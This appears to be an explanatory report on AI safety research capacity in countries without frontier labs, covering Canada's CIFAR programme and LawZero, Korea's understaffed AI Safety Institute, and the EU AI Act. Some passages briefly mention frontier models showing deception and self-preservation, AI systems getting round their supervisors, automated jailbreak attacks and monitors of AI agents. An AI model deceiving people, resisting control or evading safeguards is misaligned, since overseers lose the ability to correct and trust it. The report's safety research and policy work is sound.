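# AI safety research capacity in mid-sized countries without frontier labs

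## What is AI safety research capacity, and which countries are building it without a frontier lab?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm, how to measure that risk and how to reduce it. A country's capacity for this research consists of the researchers, money, computers and permissions available to it, and the results they produce. Canada, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries fund such research, although companies elsewhere, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models.

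Some AI safety researchers check whether a chatbot would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Others look inside a model to find out why it gave a false answer, or study how an AI system might get round the people supervising it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) reviewed the evidence with more than 100 experts in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. From the practices the review highlights, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) picks out threat modelling (working out in advance where a system is vulnerable), incident reporting and capability evaluations. Much of the government work in this field revolves around evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

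### Frontier models and the countries without them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier lab is a company that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Models lose frontier status as more capable ones appear, so a frontier model of 2024 is no longer one. Similarly, the declaration by governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

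Legislators have tended to classify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, because they want a criterion they can measure. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as much. Both thresholds are rough proxies for capability, and they gradually become less accurate as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

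*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses California's threshold to decide which places host a frontier developer, for lack of a better measure. It defines "AI middle-powers" as jurisdictions where, on published estimates, no locally headquartered developer had trained a model above that threshold by 30 July 2026. Its sample includes Canada, Germany and Korea. The Netherlands and the Nordic countries are not in the sample but easily meet the criterion. "Mid-sized country" is used more narrowly here to mean a rich country with strong research and no frontier lab of its own. This excludes Kenya, Nigeria and India, which are in the paper's sample.

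Some countries are hard to classify as lacking a frontier lab. Canada has Cohere, which trains and releases general-purpose models, and which Schwab and colleagues treat as a boundary case because its estimated compute falls below the threshold. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Naver and LG in Korea have also trained large language models, though not at the frontier. Korea is preparing its own frontier model project and will leave the category if the project succeeds. For now, all these countries have to deal with models from companies they can neither license nor tax. A domestic developer like Cohere gives a government a company to consult and engineers to recruit, but not access to the models where new dangers are likely to appear first.

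The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France serve only as comparators. The first two have the frontier labs. Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom as a middle power, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the city is one of the two main hubs for AI safety jobs and funding, along with the San Francisco Bay Area. Other governments have also copied the British institute. France is harder to classify. Its developer Mistral AI is a borderline case, like Cohere, so France could reasonably be included in the group. But France scored highest (8.15) on the measure of economic, military, diplomatic and other weight that Schwab and colleagues used to check their sample, where Kenya scored lowest (3.42), and Araujo and colleagues describe a French approach that put innovation ahead of safety.

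### What goes in and what comes out

AI safety research capacity depends on people, money, computing power, access to models and a legal mandate. Money is the easiest to count and perhaps the least informative. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed funding of £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, C$50 million for the Canadian one, and $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one, which had around a dozen staff. These figures cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, and Canada's larger figure probably does not mean that it was then better placed than the United States to examine a frontier model.

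The reason is that researchers' access depends on how a model is released. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a researcher needs only the computers to run it. If the model is closed, the company decides who may test it, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether testing can start before public release. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a public institute needs the company's cooperation to do meaningful tests, and may lose that cooperation if it criticises the company too forcefully.

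A legal mandate could correct the imbalance, since a body with the right to demand a model does not depend on goodwill, but few bodies have one. Schwab and colleagues found that governments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied gave almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on findings, and that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. A rich country can buy staff time and computers, within limits. The lack of a frontier lab hurts it in access and legal mandate, which are harder to get.

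The outputs of AI safety research capacity are evaluations, technical standards (agreed written methods for testing a system or managing its risks), tests in local languages, research papers, trained people, and advice to government. Some of these leave the country more easily than others. A paper is available everywhere on the day it appears, and a new PhD can take a job in London. Advice to a ministry stays in the country, and a test of how a model behaves in Korean or Danish is most useful to speakers of that language.

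How a government divides its budget therefore gives some indication of what it will keep. When Canada announced its AI safety institute, it allotted C$27 million of the C$50 million budget to CIFAR, a research organisation, to build a community of safety researchers across the country (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The National Research Council, a federal body, was to run research on government priorities such as cybersecurity. So more than half of the money was for producing papers and researchers, the outputs that move abroad most easily.

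### How safety institutes spread

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models, though some governments prefer the word "security" to "safety". Araujo and colleagues found that the first three, in the UK, the US and Japan, are all technical bodies inside government that focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI in general, and that none has regulatory powers. Their work covers research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations are part of each.

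The model for government AI safety institutes is British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute is now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US also announced its own institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

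At the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May 2024 to work towards an international network of AI safety institutes. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories praise the creation of institutes that do safety research, testing or guidance, and voice a "shared ambition" to connect them. The statement contains no deadline or budget, and no signatory promised in it to found an institute. Germany signed, but its National Security Council did not decide to set up an institute until 8 June 2026. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, read that decision as carrying out the Seoul commitment.

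The network dates from November 2024, according to UK AISI. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, its members dropped "safety institutes" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and lists the UK as coordinator. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the US institute's name that year, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and, as Wählisch notes, gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. The network has since completed a first guide to good practice in evaluation.

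Membership is uneven among the mid-sized countries. The table draws on the Seoul statement, the list of ten members in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and Wählisch's September 2026 list of countries with institutes.

| Country | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Network member, July 2026 | National institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes, announced November 2024 |
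| Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Only through the EU | Yes, announced August 2026 |
| Netherlands | Only through the EU | Only through the EU | Not on Wählisch's list |
| Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Only through the EU | Only through the EU | Not on Wählisch's list |
| Norway, Iceland | No | No | Not on Wählisch's list |

### The EU AI Act and the AI Office

For the EU members in that table, much of the legal mandate belongs to EU institutions. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and high-risk uses that carry heavier duties, such as software that sorts job applications. According to the Commission, an amending law postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August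 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Separate rules for models are already in force. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office enforces the model rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI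 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its staff is small for this work, at 36 people according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems, but not its rules for the models. The German institute will not enforce the model rules either. Pralle and colleagues describe its mandate as purely non-regulatory.

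Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). EU laws extend to them through the EEA Joint Committee, which adds the laws to the EEA Agreement, as the Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* describes. The AI Act is moving through this process slowly. In a December 2024 note reproduced in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, an entry in Europalov's Norwegian record of EU legislation, the ministry accepts that the Act is relevant to the EEA but identifies two hurdles. Norway's parliament must consent, and the AI Office's exclusive power over general-purpose models needs special wording because it would give an EU body authority over Norwegian matters. An undated Europalov entry, *Kunstig intelligens, komiteen for (C129100)*, lists the Act as still under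 assessment in the EEA states outside the EU, including Iceland.

Norway had no AI law in place when the AI Office's powers began, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). On 30 October, the government opened a consultation on the amended Act, but Teige's *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) stresses that the consultation changes no existing rule. The government is also working on an AI safety strategy, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026).

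Norwegians and Icelanders may get some of the benefit anyway. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that safety measures under the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and companies will not want to build a separate model for each market. They also cite the opposing view that companies can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full paperwork. Each argument could be right for different duties in the Act.

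### A test for distinct value

Governments usually defend these programmes by citing what they produce, such as papers, tests and a seat in the network. These outputs don't show whether the national effort made a difference, because someone else might have done the same work. Mid-sized countries say they contribute model evaluations, technical standards, testing in local languages and trained researchers. Each of these contributions has distinct value if, without the national effort, nobody would have made it, or nobody would have made it as well or as soon.

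Suppose the German institute tests how well a new model can break into computer networks. The developer has probably run such tests, UK AISI may have done so before release, and the AI Office can demand the results. The German test adds something if it finds what the others missed, or if German ministries act on it when they would have ignored a foreign report or could not have seen one. It adds little if it confirms, two months later, findings that had already been widely read. A repeat test has some value as a check, but a group of institutes could share that work. Duplication is an old worry. Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that safety institutes duplicate existing bodies, such as those that write standards, and Wählisch wants the German institute to have "a job of its own".

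The *International AI Safety Report* shows how hard it can be to credit one country for safety work. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded the Mila institute in Montréal and holds a research chair under Canada's national AI strategy, but the UK government commissioned the report and its secretariat is in UK AISI. Canada's safety institute cannot take the credit, because the countries at Bletchley asked for the series a year before Canada announced the institute. If anything, the report influenced the institute, since Brooks reports that CIFAR's new programme took the report as its first guide to research priorities. Canada's long support for university research has a fair claim to some credit, but how much depends on whether another chair could have brought 29 nations and the experts along, which cannot be tested. Most judgements of distinct value similarly rest on indirect evidence about who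 did the work first, who else could have done it, and whether anyone used the result.

The rival claim is that national programmes mainly train researchers for hubs such as San Francisco and London. On this view, a mid-sized country pays for doctorates and first research grants, and then the researchers leave for the hubs, where the employers and funders are. Their work may well make AI safer for everyone, but the country that paid ends up with little expertise of its own, and the hubs might have found other recruits anyway. Supporting the claim would require evidence that most of the trained researchers leave, that few come back, and that the work still done at home repeats work done elsewhere. Evidence that people leave is not enough alone, because a researcher in London who advises Ottawa or works with a laboratory in Seoul still contributes partly to that country's capacity.

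Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, is even more pessimistic. He thinks countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining frontier development through their own laws, and can more realistically govern how people and firms use the models. His argument is about regulation rather than research, but a government deciding where a hospital or a power grid may use a foreign model has to know how that model fails. If Leicht is right, the case for national research capacity is narrower and depends more on the research that is used within the country.

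## How has Canada built on its university research?

Canada had a strong community of AI researchers well before it had a policy on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did much of their groundbreaking work there, and Canada was the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, according to University of Toronto computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, quoted in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). When the government wanted safety research, it mostly gave new money to an existing system. Three national AI institutes were already running (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton), and CIFAR was already paying leading researchers through its Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

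### A small institute and a research programme outside it

The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, leads the institute, and the National Research Council carries out its government-directed research. CIFAR runs the academic side with C$27 million of the original C$50 million, which would leave about C$23 million for the ministry's own work and the council's projects. Brooks gives no staff number in the launch announcement, so the size of the government team is unclear.

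ISED funds the academic programme through the institute. CIFAR calls for proposals and awards grants to professors, who mostly use them to hire postdoctoral researchers (recent PhD graduates on short contracts). Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, calls the programme the institute's "independent scientific research engine". Papernot directs it with Catherine Régis, a health law scholar at the Université de Montréal and Mila. A research council guides them, and its nine other members come from the three AI institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia.

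Under this arrangement, ministers do not choose individual projects. But the AI institutes help to steer a programme whose grants go largely to their own researchers, which is probably hard to avoid in a small field.

The institute funds research and informs policy, as Lowey reports, but it has no regulatory authority. Canada also has no general AI law for it to help enforce, because the government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

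Papernot and Régis chose to begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy breaches and discrimination, rather than the possibility that an AI far more intelligent than humans could threaten human survival. They also excluded research on AI's environmental impact to save money for safety. They expect the programme's work to be public and generally open source, so that others can check it.

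### What the grants have paid for

CIFAR announced the first ten projects in June 2025. Each received a one-year "Catalyst" grant of C$100,000, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Every team included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Mila researchers worked on five projects, and Vector and Amii researchers on three each, with one project shared between Mila and Amii.

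The first round therefore went to teams led by people CIFAR already supported. The programme could start quickly because these researchers had laboratories and students, but its effect is harder to measure because some of them might have done similar work anyway. The clearest addition is the postdoctoral researchers, whom the grants pay to work on safety.

Bengio's project examines why a language model gives the answers it does. When asked to explain an answer, a model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached that answer. Bengio proposed to train an AI system to look for the hidden reasons behind a statement and assess whether they are accurate. He would use generative flow networks, which learn to produce explanations in proportion to a score. If one explanation scores twice as high as another, the network should produce it about twice as often. This yields a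 range of plausible explanations, while an ordinary search would return only the best one. Bengio eventually aims to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Gauthier Gidel, also at Mila, is working on a faster way to find a model's weaknesses. Human testers can spend a long time looking for a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In image recognition, researchers can calculate which small changes to a picture are most likely to fool the system. Gidel's project adapts these methods to language models, which is harder because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. An efficient automatic attack would let developers test their models more thoroughly before release, and would presumably help government testing teams too.

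Other projects deal with AI in particular settings. Alán Aspuru-Guzik at Vector is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories that run experiments autonomously. These include a black box recorder like those used in aviation, several AI systems that oversee the laboratory, and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions. In Alberta and Saskatchewan, Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn are building CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference. They plan to distribute it through civil society organisations around the world.

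The programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025 and involved more than 55 experts, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. The ten Catalyst grants account for C$1 million of this. The remaining C$1.4 million matches the maximum funding for two larger "networks", which can each receive up to C$700,000 and run for two or three years. CIFAR launched networks that November on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality. The first year's awards came to about 9 percent of the C$27 million, so most of the money was still available.

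The second Catalyst round, in March 2026, gave just over C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities. CIFAR's list names an AI Chair on only two of the teams, which suggests that the programme had begun to reach beyond its original group of researchers. Earlier research showed that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's beliefs. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto are studying whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when people use it repeatedly. They will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare those who talk to the chatbot repeatedly with those who talk to it once. They also want to separate the effect of familiarity from that of messages tailored to what the person said before.

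Another Toronto researcher, Michael Inzlicht, is testing when a chatbot's apparent empathy leads people to trust medical advice they should question. A team at the University of British Columbia is working out how to certify an AI system for a specific professional role, such as one in healthcare or finance. Victoria Lemieux, also at British Columbia, is developing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI themselves, with partners including a member of the Secwepemc Nation. Some of these questions depend on Canadian conditions, so a lab in San Francisco would be less likely to take them up. For example, one project will compare how well AI corrects false beliefs in English-speaking and French-speaking communities.

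In the review of the programme's first year, Davidson highlights two projects: CIPHER, a Mila project on the risks of companion chatbots, and a Vector study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. The review explains the purpose of each but gives no results. This isn't surprising for one-year grants announced in mid-2025, since academic papers often appear well after the funding ends. Until results appear, the case for the programme rests mainly on the quality of its researchers and their questions.

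### What the 2026 strategy gives the institute

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, promises C$50 million "to expand the capabilities" of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute is to use the money to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models".

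The C$50 million in the 2026 strategy is most likely new money, although the amount is the same as in 2024. The government promised the 2024 money to establish the institute, as The Logic reported at the time, whereas the 2026 money is for expanding it. CFJC Today describes the 2026 money as "an additional $50 million", and Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, lists it among top-ups to existing programmes. The strategy also identifies some other funding as earlier commitments, such as C$50 million over five years for the government's job-matching website, which it attributes to the 2025 budget.

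The line on the institute has no reference to an earlier budget, but it also has no number of years and no explanation of how the new sum relates to the old one. If the two are separate, the government has promised the institute C$100 million in all. That total isn't enough to work out the institute's annual budget or CIFAR's share of the second C$50 million. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026) reports that the federal budget of November 2026 includes funding for AI governance. Some of this may be the money promised in June.

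The C$50 million is about 2 percent of the C$2.3 billion in new and expanded funding that a government spokesperson attributed to the strategy. The Logic called it "a small boost to AI safety research". The same strategy has C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, McLauchlan (2026) notes in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Academic critics had already complained about this balance in *Federal budget 2025*, a commentary on the previous year's budget. It argues that the government was paying mainly for AI adoption while playing down regulation and guardrails.

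The government argues that safety helps adoption because people will use AI more once they have grounds to trust it. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a study that the strategy cites, and only 12 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Régis and Papernot made a similar argument for their programme in 2025. This is a sensible reason to fund safety research, but it could put the institute in an awkward position. A good evaluation sometimes finds that a popular product is unsafe, and publishing that finding would lower trust in the short run.

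The strategy's other safety measures include a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, renewed funding for work on AI standards, and ways to mark AI-generated content. The government promises to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. It also plans privacy and online safety laws, though Riehl found few details on how it would regulate the AI sector. None of the measures listed under AI safety would require a frontier lab to give the institute a model to test.

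### LawZero

Canada's largest public commitment to AI safety research since the institute opened has gone to LawZero, a non-profit outside government. Bengio launched it in June 2025, the same month CIFAR announced the grant for his guardrail project. LawZero grew out of Mila, and many of its researchers have links to Mila. Its founding argument is that frontier models are developing dangerous behaviours, including deception and attempts to preserve themselves.

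LawZero's response is "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and create guardrails for them. An agent might run code, send messages or spend money on someone's behalf. A guardrail checks what the agent is about to do and can stop it if the action looks harmful. To work, the monitor has to be more trustworthy than the agent and capable enough to understand what the agent is doing. Understanding agents takes more capability as they improve, which helps explain why LawZero needs far more computing power than a university grant can buy.

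On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding for LawZero, which gives the total as up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The article describes what LawZero intends to build but no test of a working Scientist AI, so the two governments are funding Bengio's approach and team rather than a demonstrated product.

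Canada's share is one and a half times the total it has promised its own safety institute since 2024, assuming the institute's two sums are separate, and more than five times the budget of the whole CIFAR programme. A single large project can pay for computers and engineers that a dozen professors with small grants could not afford. But this project depends heavily on one idea. If monitoring agents with a separate AI system doesn't work well, the smaller CIFAR grants, which cover many questions, may prove the better investment.

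LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Two governments now have a large stake in it, which may make government pressure harder to resist. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has already described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

LawZero is also arguably a product of Canada's university system, since public money supported Bengio and many of his colleagues for years. The organisation has kept its main base in Montréal and is expanding abroad from there, whereas the usual worry is that Canadian research ends up in foreign companies.

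### Can small grants produce a body that tests frontier models?

There is still reason to doubt that Canada is building the ability to test frontier models. A Catalyst grant of C$100,000 that supports two postdoctoral researchers leaves C$50,000 for each, before any spending on computers. The grant ends after a year, after which they may need to find other jobs. A testing team has to stay together, because it gets better with practice and must be ready when a company releases a new model. None of the first ten projects set out to examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, although Gidel's automatic attacks could help with such testing. The Vector study of 11 models is closer, but its subject is reliability and accuracy.

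Computing power is another weakness. The federal government committed C$2 billion to computing in its 2024 budget, but Papernot said this was "really just keeping us afloat", giving academics just enough to do their research. By comparison, Amazon's chief executive said in early 2025 that he expected the company's capital expenditure to average about US$25 billion a quarter that year, mostly on AI for its cloud business. At that rate, Amazon would spend the CIFAR programme's entire budget in under two hours. Testing a model costs far less than building the data centres to train and run it, so the comparison is a little unfair, but even a modest testing programme needs a reliable supply of computers.

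Régis and Papernot say the grants are meant to build a community of safety researchers whom policymakers and regulators can draw on. They do not present the grants as a substitute for a testing body. Papernot argues that even AI developers understand little about how general-purpose models work, so a government that wants to oversee AI first needs enough people who can study it. The programme also gives longer grants to its networks. Régis told the same 2025 webinar that there were no easy solutions to the gap with private spending, but that it would keep growing if governments did not fund independent research.

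Papernot's more ambitious reply is that research can make testing cheaper for the public. Some cryptographic methods let one party prove a fact to another without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use them to prove that a model has a required property while keeping the model secret. The developer would bear most of the cost and the government would only have to check the proof, which would suit a country without a frontier lab very well. But this works only if the developer takes part and the property can be defined precisely. "Will not help a terrorist" is much harder to define than, say, "was not trained on this set of medical records".

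The criticism is therefore right about what the grants can do, but it applies more to the government side of the institute, whose job this would be. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) repeated the promise of transparent model evaluations when launching the strategy, and the second C$50 million could pay for a permanent team to carry them out. The institute can also learn from more experienced testers abroad, since Canada renewed its AI security partnership with the United Kingdom in October 2026 (ISED, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). If most of the new money instead goes into further one-year grants, more people in Canada will know how to test a frontier model, but the country will still have no team responsible for doing so.

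## How does Korea combine a safety institute with industrial policy?

Korea has a permanent government team for testing AI models, which Canada still lacks, but in September 2026 the team had only six technical staff. They work at the Korea AI Safety Institute, which opened on 27 November 2024 within a state laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is behind the institute, also runs Korea's programmes for building large AI models. In 2027 the ministry plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about US$3.5 billion) to try to build a frontier model, and the state will receive shares in return. The testers may then have to judge a product that the government partly owns.

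### An institute inside a state laboratory

Helping Korean companies was part of the institute's purpose from the beginning. Its founding plan, as described in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* (2024), had three goals: to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, improve safety policy, and help domestic AI companies make their products safe.

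The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists three main sections. The policy section works with institutes abroad and handles national security risks. The framework section classifies risks, evaluates models and builds the equipment for doing so. The research section does more basic work on AI safety.

The institute also launched an AI Safety Consortium of 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies on its opening day. Asia Business Daily reported that each member set out what it could contribute. The consortium was a quick way for an institute with few staff to gain expertise and contacts, but it also made partners of companies whose models the institute might have to test.

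The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. By September 2026, its evaluation office had seven people. One worked on law and norms, and the other six tested whether a model can help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get round its safeguards. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports these evaluation office figures from documents that Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the ministry and the institute. They don't show whether the whole institute has reached 30.

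The 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, or about $6.6 million. This is apparently after a large rise, since the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, spoke of sharply increased funding for 2026 in an interview with Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*. Lee Jeong-heon's office compared Korea with three other countries:

| Country | Staff, September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget (won) |
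|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | About 30 in the whole institute (2024 plan) | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long run | More than 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion |

The staff numbers probably make Korea look worse than it is, because the Korean figure counts only people who test models, while the others may include other staff. The budgets are easier to compare. Britain spends almost 14 times as much as Korea, and the American centre, though small for the country with the most frontier labs, spends more than twice as much as Korea.

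The institute is also short of computing power. It uses five servers fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to test the largest models properly. The shortage matters most for open models, which the institute has to run itself. At one byte per parameter, one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory, and testers who want to try thousands of attacks need many copies running at once.

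### What ETRI provides and what it costs

Putting the institute inside ETRI let the government open it quickly. The ministry presented its plan on 18 October 2024 and the institute opened less than six weeks later, before the National Assembly passed the law that now provides its legal basis. ETRI already had engineers it could lend, a payroll for new staff, and experts with long experience of international technical standards, all of which a separate agency would have had to arrange for itself.

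The drawbacks were visible at the opening, when Asia Business Daily pointed out that the institute was short of staff, while its British counterpart had about 130 people and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year. Lee Jeong-heon argues that an ETRI affiliate cannot easily recruit specialists or evaluate models independently. Lee wants the Assembly to amend the law so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments, according to Kim's report on staffing.

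Independence from ETRI would help with appointments, but it may not solve the problem of pay. A separate ministry unit, set up in July 2026 to develop public AI services, tried to recruit 26 specialists as fixed-term officials. Only 11 passed the selection and four of those withdrew, leaving seven (서, 2026, *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*). For 23 of the 26 posts, the normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won. AI developers with more than 12 years' experience were earning about 107 million won on average in early 2025, and some at large companies made close to 200 million with bonuses. An independent safety institute on the same public pay scale would presumably have similar trouble recruiting. The power to set salaries may therefore help the institute more than a separate legal status would.

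There may also be too few people to recruit. Park Ji-hwan, head of the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told 김 that Korea has public programmes to train AI researchers, chip engineers and security specialists, but none with a full curriculum for people who test whether AI is reliable. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in saying this, but having six evaluators after two years is consistent with his complaint.

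### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the law promotes the AI industry, and lawmakers put that share at 80 to 90 percent, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). The act also gives the safety institute a legal basis by providing for the science minister to establish, designate or operate a body that analyses AI safety risks and cooperates with others on them.

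The Act requires extra care with two kinds of AI. One is "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for example by helping to decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company must check whether its product falls into this category before offering it, and can ask the ministry for a ruling if it isn't sure. The company must also tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. A different agency, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), handles this part of the Act. *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026) reports that all eight NIA staff assigned to it also have other duties.

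"High-performance" AI is closer to the safety institute's work. Article 32 requires developers of these systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A September 2025 draft of the enforcement decree, which contains the detailed rules, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations. This figure makes sense only as a total for training, as in California's law. Lee describes it as operations per second, but no computer comes close to that speed.

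Published estimates still put Korean models below that threshold, so Article 32 would for now mainly affect foreign companies that offer frontier models in Korea. The article also leaves risk assessment to the developer, so the institute still depends on a company's voluntary cooperation to test a closed model.

The penalties are unlikely to worry a large company. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with €35 million under the EU AI Act, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean start-ups still find the law burdensome. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98 percent of 101 AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply. Civil society groups, by contrast, say the Act requires a lot of paperwork but does little to make the resulting systems safe, and gives people harmed by AI few remedies. Both complaints can be true,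 because a small company may struggle with documents that a large one can produce without changing its product.

The AI Basic Act may become stricter. Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would allow the state to designate and manage models that could gravely threaten national security or public safety. In November, the presidential AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover, will get separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Separate legislation could complicate the institute's position, since its tests for hacking and biological risks are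 relevant to both national security and ordinary product safety.

### Helping companies while judging their models

At the opening, Kim Myung-joo said the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". He also promised it would remove obstacles for Korean AI companies going abroad, and that the consortium would share solutions so that safety rules did not hinder them.

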